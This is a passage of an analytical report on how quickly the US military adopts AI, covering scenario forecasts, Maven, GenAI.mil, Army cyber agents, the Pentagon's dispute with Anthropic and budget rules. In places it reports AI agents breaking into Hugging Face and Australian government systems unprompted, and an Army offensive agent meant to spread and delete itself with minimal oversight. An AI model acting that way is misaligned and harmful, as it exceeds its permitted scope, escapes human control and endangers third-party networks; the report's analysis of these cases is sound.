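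Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own. Their estimate of decades is therefore not a forecast for the Pentagon, and whether it can be used as one depends on which of their reasons for slow adoption also apply to the military. The safety limit applies only in part, since a government that fears losing a war can waive its own rules. Learning through use might be even harder for an armed force, because a missile defence may go years without facing an enemy missile, while a hospital tool is used on new patients every day.

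The replies are also incomplete. An agent that can use a staff officer's software would save engineers some of the work of connecting databases, but it would still need network approval, and units would still have to rehearse. So the disagreement is about how much of the lag comes from office work, which a better AI can do faster, and how much comes from rehearsal and permission.

Özcan and colleagues write both positions into their scenarios as starting assumptions. *The Plateau* assumes that complex business integration takes "years, not months", while *Take-off* assumes that it happens faster than in any earlier technological revolution. The agents in *The Plateau* are unreliable, whereas those in *Take-off* can run a whole research programme. One can consistently believe that today's AI would spread slowly and that a superintelligence would spread fast, but the scenarios can't be evidence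 for this because Özcan and colleagues chose the speeds.

### Different purposes

These works are a small sample, and few of them try to forecast when armed forces will adopt AI. Aschenbrenner comes closest, because he calls his claims about The Project descriptive and gives years for them. He was also arguing for a policy and, as Lawfare reported at the time, raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis. His dates could still be right, but he had a financial interest in the thesis behind them.

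The Centre for Future Generations designed its five scenarios mainly for policymakers. Its summary, *The future of AI*, says the team chose them as thought-provoking starting points as well as for their plausibility. AI automates command by August 2028 in one of the five, but this does not mean the chance of that happening is one in five. The British government takes a similar approach. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios that cover security and geopolitics, and Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as ranging from slowing progress to take-off. GO-Science's earlier edition states that such scenarios "are not predictions".

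The British method also leaves out policy interventions so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. This is a serious gap for a study of military adoption, because a decision to rush a weapon through testing is a policy intervention. A scenario could follow the method correctly and describe superhuman AI in detail without including when the British Army could use it.

The stories aren't independent either. *AI 2027* came out about three months before *Arms Race*, and the two share much of their plot. In both, China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027. In *Arms Race* and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States hits China's main AI complex with a cyberattack in February 2028. Their agreement that AI takes over military operations around the middle of 2028 should therefore count for little more than one estimate.

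## Which military functions do the scenarios expect to change first?

In the scenarios, AI enters military work in roughly this order: cyber operations, data analysis and intelligence, weapons research, strategic advice, command, and autonomous weapons. Only *AI 2027* covers the whole sequence, but *Arms Race* and Aschenbrenner also put hacking early and drones or robots late.

The scenarios include little explanation of why the functions should change in this order. Scott Alexander expects hacking early because an attacker needs no laboratory or explosives, but that explains only the first step.

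### Five ideas in a footnote

In footnote 19 of the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland list five things that Agent-5 might provide to keep its promise of new weapons "within a few months", and call the list very incomplete:

- Undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once so that the enemy can't retaliate. This might take a few thousand drones.
- Small attack drones like those that pilots now steer by video link, but with no need for a signal. A few spies could smuggle in large numbers and launch them at datacentres and bases from a few kilometres away.
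- Military intelligence. Agent-5 would work through the data that close to a million Americans now process, faster and with more attention to each item.
- Command and control, where Agent-5 beats every human strategist in simulations.
- Espionage and counter-espionage, including hacking, recruiting sources, surveillance and interrogation.

The footnote gives no dates or order. The first two ideas need factories, while the other three mostly need Agent-5 to gain access to existing networks, so one promise of "a few months" seems unlikely to hold for all five.

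The undersea drones look likely to take the longest. A military would have to build thousands of them, and they would have to find vessels designed to stay hidden and receive attack orders underwater, where radio barely carries. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that he doubts AI will make a disarming first strike feasible. The attacker would have to find nearly every weapon, including mobile launchers, in real time, and then shoot down whatever survived. He thinks the other side would more likely feel vulnerable and build more weapons.

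Attack drones that operate without a signal are much closer to existing equipment, because Ukraine already has the factories and part of the software for them. Vision of Humanity puts Ukraine's 2025 drone production at nearly five million and reports that the country's Saker Scout drones can identify 64 categories of military equipment.

### Ranking the functions by burden

A function might change sooner if it doesn't need new hardware, new networks or new connections between old ones, retraining for many people, or new legal authority. The table ranks the functions by these requirements, from lightest to heaviest. The ranking is a rough judgement, and neighbouring rows could easily swap.

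| Rank | Function | New hardware | New networks | Many people to retrain | New legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons research, up to a finished design | Little | Secure computers | No | No |
| 2 | Defending one's own networks | Little | No | No | Some, if agents act alone |
| 3 | Attacking enemy networks | Little | A way into the enemy's | No | Often |
| 4 | Data analysis and intelligence | Some, for secret data | Links to many databases | Yes, analysts | Little |
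| 5 | Strategic advice and planning | Little | Data from the whole force | Yes, staffs | No, while people decide |
| 6 | Command | Little | Links to every unit | Yes, across the force | Yes |
| 7 | New autonomous weapons | Yes, in large numbers | Often | Yes | Often |

Weapons research comes first only because its row covers design but not production. A design has no military effect until a factory builds the weapon, and the last row covers that step.

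Cyberattack and intelligence are close in how early they would change. An armed force has relatively few hackers to retrain, but they may need permission for each operation. Intelligence work raises fewer questions about who must authorize it, and an agency can start by having one team use the AI on one kind of image, though extending it to every analyst takes much longer.

The last two rows depend on how ambitious the system is. Warships have carried missile defences that can fire without human approval since at least the 1980s, so simple autonomous weapons are not new. A swarm that coordinates thousands of drones is a much larger undertaking. Command ranks above new weapons because it needs no factories, but the four questions don't cover whether officers would trust the AI with command.

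### What armed forces were using by October 2026

Army Cyber Command defends the US Army's networks and attacks enemy ones. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The task force began with a handful of roles, such as data engineer, and by October had mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says a human remains in the loop for all of this work.

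The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that their supervisors have also let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Eubank compares each agent to a new human operator, who may do only basic tasks at first. He says none has strayed so far. The command went from setting up a task force to supervised work on a real network in about six months. It has yet to decide which actions an agent may take alone, and the full team of agents is still a plan, some way from something units rely on.

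The military can also buy AI quickly. Project Griffin is an Army effort to acquire AI agents that respond to cyber intruders before a human can. The Army published its request in late August, kept it open for a week and received 108 submissions. It planned to announce two awards on 16 October, about seven weeks after publishing the request.

The same command also wants agents for attack. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents that Sam Biddle of The Intercept uncovered about a tool called ECHOTRIBBLE. It would search an enemy network for targets, copy itself onto nearby devices, disable what it found and then delete itself. According to the project page, it must work "with minimal human oversight", whereas the defensive agents are subject to checks. But the Army only asked companies for white papers in July, and as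 of 20 October there was no public evidence of a working tool.

Government hackers and defenders have also had access to some of the most cyber-capable commercial models, though not reliably. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that CISA, America's civilian cyber-defence agency, had received full access to Anthropic's model about a week earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it in April. CISA still lacked clear White House guidance on using the model.

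A week later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic-spying agency, had lost access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic had published its safety document for Mythos 5 on 9 June, so those parts of the agency had gained and lost access within about two weeks of that date. This is the fastest case of access here, and it shows that the access stage can be reversed. A scenario in which the government always keeps the newest model leaves out disputes like the one between Washington and Anthropic.

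Publicly known wartime use of AI is further along in intelligence than in cyber. During the war with Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting software, to help find targets. The use of AI for planning is further behind. Agent Network, a project in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, is developing and testing agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. As for weapons, Ukraine has many drones and some can recognise targets, but Scharre said in October 2025 that people still flew most of them remotely and that the drones hardly cooperated with each other.

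This order differs slightly from the one in the scenarios. One reason is that Maven had a head start, since it already existed when Horowitz wrote about it in 2018. Secrecy may matter more. A government that used a new model to break into an enemy's network would have little reason to announce it, while strikes on Iran are hard to hide. The public record is therefore stronger evidence that intelligence adoption is advanced than that cyber adoption is slow.

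The Pentagon is working on these functions at the same time. Its strategy has seven main projects, and one of them, Agent Network, did not have to wait for the cyber agents to succeed. The order in the scenarios makes more sense as a guess about which function will finish first.

### Why Scharre expects cyber to go fastest

In his general forecast, Scharre expects the next five to ten years to bring more drones with slightly more autonomy, better image recognition and a lot of automated office work. He expects small swarms, wider use of autonomous weapons and AI-written options for commanders in 15 to 20 years. He doesn't expect fighting to often be too fast for people to manage for another 30 or 40 years. In *AI 2027*, the same changes take about two years, but that scenario includes a superintelligence, which Scharre's forecast doesn't assume.

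The scenarios also differ in the order in which the functions finish changing. In Scharre's scenario, autonomous weapons spread while AI is still only advising commanders, and people give up control of tactics last. In *AI 2027*, officers accept taking humans out of the loop before the new weapons exist.

He expects automation to come "much, much faster" in cyber operations, the one exception to his timetable. Software already runs on computer networks, without the mud and bad weather that robots face. As in high-speed trading, a side that waits for human approval may also lose before the human has read the message. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, says that physical warfare, by contrast, is "bound by logistics".

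How fast cyber operations run is a separate question from how fast militaries will adopt AI for them. Scharre points out that a missile exchange takes hours and a ground invasion at least days, while Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. But an army could spend five years learning to use a weapon that works in a second. The stronger reason to expect fast adoption in cyber is that nobody has to manufacture, ship or maintain thousands of machines, and a new version of the software can replace the old one overnight.

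The 2026 evidence fits this reasonably well. Scharre put the US military "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten, while parts of the NSA had access to Mythos 5 within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Scharre's estimate covers adoption across a whole military and the NSA case shows only access.

He also gives a reason why attackers might adopt AI faster than defenders. Defenders worry that an unpredictable agent will lock out their own people, while an attacker may not mind much if it misbehaves on somebody else's network. This counts against the second and third rows of the table. It also matches the Army's plans, which call for close supervision of agents at home and little supervision of ECHOTRIBBLE. However, experts warned The Intercept that such agents could pass through a water utility or a small business on their way to a target.

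### Getting into the right network

The main objection is that hacking skill is only one part of a cyber operation. Attackers often spend months or years getting into a network before they need it. They have to know which machine controls the radar or the fuel pumps, and what will happen if they switch it off. In many cases someone senior must also approve the attack.

*AI 2027* supports the objection, because in this part of its story preparation matters more than the quality of the attacker's AI. When China steals Agent-2, the active part of the theft takes less than two hours, but Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years and uses an insider's administrator password. Russia also tries and fails, because it started late and infiltrated the wrong places. The American retaliation, against a datacentre with no outside connection, also mostly fails.

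Recent tests weaken the objection on access, because a model that can find its own way through a hardened network depends less on years of preparation. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier tests and no route deliberately left open. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

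AISI ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so an armed force that wanted the same performance would need a version without them, which usually requires the company's agreement. The network was also simulated, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Real incidents partly address the concern about simulation. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and into Australian government computers, though no one had told them to attack anything.

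Those agents did not have to hit a particular target at a particular time, though. A general who needs an air-defence network to fail during a raid gains little from an AI that can break into something else. If the network has no outside connection, someone may have to carry the software in. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges. It could spread on isolated networks and act without further instructions, so disconnection isn't a complete defence, but the attackers still had to know a great deal about the centrifuges.

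Better models could shorten that research too, by reading stolen manuals and mapping a network once inside, but they can't supply the legal approval. ECHOTRIBBLE's design suggests the Army would give that approval at the start, when operators set what the agents attack and where, because the agents are meant to report back as little as possible. Approving at the start would save time during an operation, but the official who signs the order would have to accept in advance whatever the agents did.

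Even quick adoption might not change the military balance much. Scharre notes that an AI that finds a software flaw also helps defenders repair it, and that AI-written software may have fewer flaws. If both sides adopt the same tools within months of each other, hacking could be the first function to change and still not give either side the decisive advantage that the scenarios describe.

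## What do Maven and GenAI.mil show about the Pentagon's speed?

Two AI systems have enough users and public history to show how fast the Pentagon adopts new software. The Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. GenAI.mil is a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial chatbots. Maven took about nine years to reach 100,000 users, while GenAI.mil passed a million in about six months. A chatbot can be useful to one person working alone, but a targeting system needs data from many other systems and a headquarters that acts on its output.

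### Maven from 2017 to 2026

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. As Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* recounts, the data-analysis company Palantir took over and built a much broader command-and-control platform. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, to outline possible targets and recommend weapons to use against them. American forces used the platform during the Kabul airlift in 2021, and in 2022 it supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces.

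Because Maven changed so much, it is hard to say when its adoption lag began. Horowitz's optimism about Maven in 2018 applied only to the original drone-video tool. A lag counted from April 2017 includes the years when Palantir was still building the later product.

Some of the delay came from budgeting and administration rather than the software. In autumn 2022 the Pentagon was dividing Maven up and moving parts of it to its Chief Digital and AI Office. Congress had passed only a continuing resolution, not a full budget, which kept spending level until mid-December and gave no money for the move. A senior official at the office said the resolution was the only thing that had prevented the whole transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The Pentagon was still changing who ran Maven in March 2026, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg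 gave the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency 30 days to hand oversight to the same AI office.

Funding for Maven came late and then grew quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. Both figures are spending limits, so they show how much demand officials expected rather than how much software they had bought.

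In his March 2026 letter, Feinberg also ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own line in the multi-year budget plan, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. No public report seems to have confirmed that the Pentagon met the deadline. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations, was already using Maven before Feinberg signed the order. The military can evidently use a system in war before it has permanent budget status, although without that status the system may be harder to extend to the rest of the force.

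The Marine Corps has since widened access to Maven. From 1 October 2026, anyone serving at any level of the covered commands can get an account on the networks they are cleared to use. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that each command must name someone to lead the rollout and that an updated implementation plan will follow separately. Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, reports that the Coast Guard also wants Maven.

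### Counting Maven's users

The latest figure comes from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Earlier figures are not very consistent with each other.

| Date | Reported users | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 5,000 | Worked out from the March 2026 figure, said to be four times as high |
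| 2024, month not given | "Tens of thousands" | Palantir's chief technology officer, speaking to Congress (Newsmax) |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol (Harper) |
| March 2026 | Over 20,000 active users | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol (Harper) |

Maven is very unlikely to have lost 30,000 users between January and March 2026, just as a war was starting. The March figure may count only active users, or it may have been out of date when Tom's Hardware printed it. The two figures for 2024 also conflict, and the higher one comes from a Palantir executive who was asking Congress for more funding.

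The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Maven's user count doubled about every seven months up to September 2026 if it was 5,000 in March 2024, but only about once a year if it had already reached 20,000 or more at some point in 2024. Either way, Maven gained most of its users in the last two or three of its nine years. Mazol links the latest jump to the war with Iran, but officials were already citing growing demand when they raised the contract ceiling in May 2025.

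None of these figures measures how much people use Maven. An officer who logs in once during a course and an analyst who works in it all day might each count as one user. The 100,000 users are only about 3% of the roughly three million people Mazol counts in the department, though most of those people have no reason to look for targets.

Maven's effect on older software is a better sign of integration. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). When a headquarters switches off the old system, its staff have to work in the new one. Stanley has also described newer uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting, which suggests that Maven is spreading to offices that have little to do with targeting.

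### Faster targeting in the war with Iran

According to figures Steckler attributes to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, which finds objects in images, raised that to 1,000. When Palantir's platform added Claude, Anthropic's language model, the figure rose to 5,000.

The last step is a real example of a force adopting a better model quickly because it already has a platform, data connections and trained users. But the evidence is thin because it rests on one official's numbers, with no account of what counts as processing a target, how many people did the work or how many targets were wrong. Tom's Hardware cites research that puts "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting at 25% under variable conditions, but doesn't explain what the researchers measured.

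Maven also seems to have cut the number of people needed for targeting. Tom's Hardware reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. But sensors, networks and weapons also improved in the two decades between the cells, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That is around 7% of the 5,000 a day that they could reportedly process with Claude. The gap suggests that the speed of finding targets was no longer the main limit on the campaign, although some gap is expected because staff reject some targets and process others more than once. Once staff can process thousands of targets a day, a model ten times faster adds little without more aircraft, munitions and people to approve the strikes.

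Stanley, who credits Maven with helping to make the strikes possible, raised one of these other limits in September, when he asked whether American supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years. He said the Pentagon was not good at connecting its logistics data to procurement and suppliers. The Pentagon had started work on this after the war exposed the problem. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, adds that Stanley wants a clearer view of how many munitions the department has.

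Steckler argues that the faster strikes have neither led to strategic success nor fundamentally changed how America fights. He compares them with the Vietnam War, in which counts of sorties and bombs were a notoriously poor measure of success. A commander who can strike 340 targets a day still has to know which ones matter and how the enemy will respond. The Iran war is evidence that AI can speed up one staff process on a large scale, but not that the same AI can shift the balance of power between two states. Iran is also a far weaker opponent than China.

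Maven has not removed people from the decision to strike. Palantir says humans remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. The closest thing to delegation is a plan described in March by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the geospatial agency. He said Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, with no human involved in producing or distributing it. Analysts who no longer check reports give up some control, but much less than the senior officers do in *AI 2027*.

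### GenAI.mil

When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the Defense Department were using generative AI, mostly models that military laboratories had built. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and all five of its armed services later adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI platform for general use. The Pentagon added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the platform in August 2026.

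The number of GenAI.mil users rose very quickly and then may have levelled off. It was 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September Mazol still gave the total as 1.7 million. He estimated that about half a million of those users used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That would be about one in six of the department's people.

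Other reports contradict him. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is three times Mazol's later estimate of half a million. The day after Mazol's figures appeared, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed an even larger number to a top defence official. Two million people can't have used the portal in one week if only 1.7 million have ever used it, so the officials are probably counting different things. Mazol's estimate is the most useful figure here because it is at least an attempt to measure habitual use.

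Most of the known uses are office work, such as generating reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). By April, staff had also built 100,000 agents to help with their jobs. Some units have integrated AI more deeply. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a Pentagon team moved into a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The team then enlisted the division's cyber officers to help spread the agent to others. Even this small-scale integration took engineers who sat with the unit and learned how it worked. Although the Pentagon can give a million people a login at once, it can't send a team of engineers to every unit.

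GenAI.mil's rollout also looks slower when measured from when the technology became available. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the department took about three years to offer nearly everyone a commercial chatbot. ChatGPT itself took about three years and nine months to reach the portal. The delay may be partly because officials didn't think a chatbot was urgent, and they would be less likely to think that about a superintelligence.

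### The 30-day target and the 18-month approval

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and aims to deploy the latest models much faster, within 30 days of their public release. It treats testing requirements as possible "blockers", which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. It also argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI.

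The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with the approval, called an authority to operate, that software needs to run on a government network. Edwards reports that the department has cut the time to choose a vendor to days, but that this approval can still take up to 18 months and the department is reviewing the process. Most frontier models are surpassed in less than 18 months, so if every new model needed a fresh approval of that length, the Pentagon would always be using old ones.

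The Pentagon can only meet its 30-day target by approving a platform once and then giving each new model on it a much shorter check. GenAI.mil and Maven both make this possible in principle. A better version of Gemini could plausibly reach GenAI.mil within a month, because Google already has a contract, an approved connection and over a million users. A model from a company with none of these would take longer. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon around March 2026, and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil about five months later, in August, though the deal may have covered other work. There seems to be no public record of how often the Pentagon has met the target.

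Secret networks are a bigger obstacle. In September, nine months after GenAI.mil launched, Mazol described a plan to extend frontier models from the department's controlled unclassified network to its secret and top-secret networks and its most restricted programmes. He also said that the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It has asked Congress to pay for government-owned data centres under its AI Arsenal programme. *AI 2027* assumes that secure clusters would be ready for Agent-5, which would require the Pentagon to start building them well before the superintelligence existed.

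The offices meant to make military AI trustworthy have not kept pace with the expansion of access. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the shortage could make it harder to teach the force when to trust a machine. The Pentagon may therefore lose some of the time it saved on access to delays in integration.

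### How the Pentagon lost access to Claude

Claude was one of the first frontier models approved for secret work. It ran in classified environments through Palantir's platform, so the access stage was over, at least for people using Maven. American forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

Then the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that he issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. The decision barred Anthropic's products from the department's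 contracts and from contractors' work for the department.

Official exclusion took four days, but removal was much slower. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which was starting at about the same time, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expected that removing Claude from classified networks could take up to 18 months. The fivefold rise in targets processed each day therefore depended on a model that the Pentagon had already decided to remove. Another company's model may be able to replace it, but nobody has published figures for Maven without Claude.

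Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one law, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. They did not require proof that Anthropic intended harm.

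Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is sympathetic to Anthropic, notes that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train their own models and most update them. Anthropic differed from the others by insisting on limits in the contract.

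Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A week later, 17 former national security officials backed the company in a court filing, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, and that the exclusion would deprive the government of advanced AI. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

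As of late November 2026, the exclusion was still in force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic had refused. His answer does not rule out other uses, and the government remains interested in Anthropic's Mythos models for cyber defence.

The units using Maven had started to depend on Claude before the Pentagon excluded it, unlike the parts of the NSA that briefly had Mythos 5. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, it would have kept Claude but given up some of the uses it wanted AI for, including the autonomous weapons that matter most in the scenarios. Steckler notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without Anthropic's guardrails, though both then faced criticism and resignations. If the government ran its own AGI project, as Aschenbrenner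 expects, it would avoid disputes over terms of use, but only after it had taken control of the project.

### Which stage has become shorter

The Pentagon now gets access to commercial models on unclassified networks much faster than before. The first department-wide chatbot took about three years, while a new version of a model already in use could take about a month. The evidence for secret networks is mixed, because Claude was available there early through Palantir, when GenAI.mil was not yet, but then lost its place.

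The Pentagon has fielded Maven faster since 2024, helped by a larger contract and then a war. This is weaker evidence of how fast it can field other systems, because Maven's users mostly need an account, a screen and some training, rather than a new aircraft or warhead.

The smaller targeting cell, the retired data systems and the 101st Airborne's agent show that parts of the force have changed how they work. Integration also includes rewriting doctrine, retraining a whole corps and moving decisions to a different level of command, and neither case shows how long those changes take. Officials disagree on the number of logins, but even an agreed count couldn't measure that time.

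The two cases therefore partly support the speed of adoption in *AI 2027*. Military leaders could plausibly talk to Agent-5 within a month of its completion if it ran on a platform they already used, the secure computers were in place and the terms of use were agreed. The scenario then gives senior officers about six months to accept operations without human approval, but in nine years of Maven they have not done so for any publicly known strike.

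## How long do budgets and buying rules delay a new system?

The Pentagon can add a new model to GenAI.mil quickly because it already has a contract and a budget for the portal. A capability that needs its own money normally must go through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), the process the Pentagon uses to decide what to fund. If Congress causes no delay, a system invented in December 2027 gets its first money through PPBE in October 2029, 22 months later. Faster routes can fund software and prototypes within weeks or months, but not a large force.

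### The four phases of PPBE

In the planning phase, Pentagon leaders set priorities for the future force in the Defense Planning Guidance. In programming, each military department and defense agency writes a Program Objective Memorandum (POM), which recommends five years of spending on people, units and equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose analysts report to the defense secretary, leads this phase. In budgeting, staff turn the first year of the POM into a detailed request, which the President sends to Congress. In execution, which starts once Congress has provided the money, the Pentagon signs contracts and checks what it received.

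The American fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2030 starts in October 2029. Work on each year's budget typically begins more than two years before the fiscal year starts, according to the Congressional Research Service, so in a normal spring the Pentagon is spending one budget, defending the next in Congress and writing the one after that.

### A capability that appears in December 2027

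Suppose a laboratory finishes a superhuman planning AI in December 2027, the month in which superintelligence arrives in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The Army wants a new programme to put it in every headquarters. The usual calendar would be:

- **December 2027:** The Pentagon has almost finished its fiscal 2029 budget, which is due in Congress about two months later. The AI is too late for it.
- **Spring and summer 2028:** The Army writes the AI into its POM for fiscal 2030 to 2034.
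- **Autumn 2028:** Reviewers compare the Army's plan with those of the other services and settle the budget request.
- **Early 2029:** The President sends the fiscal 2030 budget to Congress.
- **October 2029:** The Army can start spending, if Congress has passed the budget.

The Army would have to hurry to manage this. If work on the fiscal 2030 budget begins more than two years before the fiscal year starts, it begins before October 2027, so the Army would have to add the AI to a budget already in preparation. If the Army misses the summer 2028 deadline, the AI goes into the fiscal 2031 budget and the wait grows to 34 months.

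The early 2029 date is also doubtful. A new president takes office that January, and new administrations usually send their first full budget to Congress in the spring, several months late.

The wait for money may add less than 22 months to the adoption lag. If the Army can pay for a trial from funds it already has, it can use those months to test the AI and connect it to data. PPBE then delays only the rollout to the rest of the force.

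### Rules that make the wait longer

Congress provides defence money in separate categories. The Pentagon normally has two years to commit research and development money, three years for most procurement and one year for operations and maintenance. Software fits these categories badly because the same engineers may fix a fault, add a feature and install the program at a new base in a single week. A manager who runs out of money in one category can't simply use money from another.

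A second rule covers new starts, which are programmes or activities that Congress hasn't funded before. The Pentagon has to notify Congress or get its approval before beginning one, even if it has money to spare. It generally can't begin one under a continuing resolution, which keeps spending at roughly last year's level. The Pentagon's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* says that America's adversaries don't face this disruption.

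Fiscal 2027 is a current example. Congress passed a resolution that froze spending levels through 11 December 2026 (Hadley, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, 2026). The Space Force had to put its new programmes on hold until then (Williams, *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding*, 2026). By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none (the law firm Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026), and the White House budget office was preparing for another resolution, to run until 31 March.

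A programme due to start in October 2026 could therefore lose six months. The same delay three years later would push the planning AI's funding to April 2030, 28 months after the AI appeared. Fiscal 2025 was the first full year the armed forces spent under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If that happened again in fiscal 2030 and Congress made no exception for the AI, the wait would be 34 months.

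Congress does make exceptions, known as anomalies. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) says the White House's latest requests include $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project and permission to begin production of a new battleship. Some of these requests have met resistance. A planning AI that was clearly better than any human staff would be a strong candidate for an exception, since it would cost far less than a battleship.

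### Faster routes and their time limits

The Pentagon has several ways to buy things more quickly. Most speed up contracts and management but don't provide money. Reprogramming, which doesn't speed up either, provides money by moving funds that Congress has already approved for one purpose to another.

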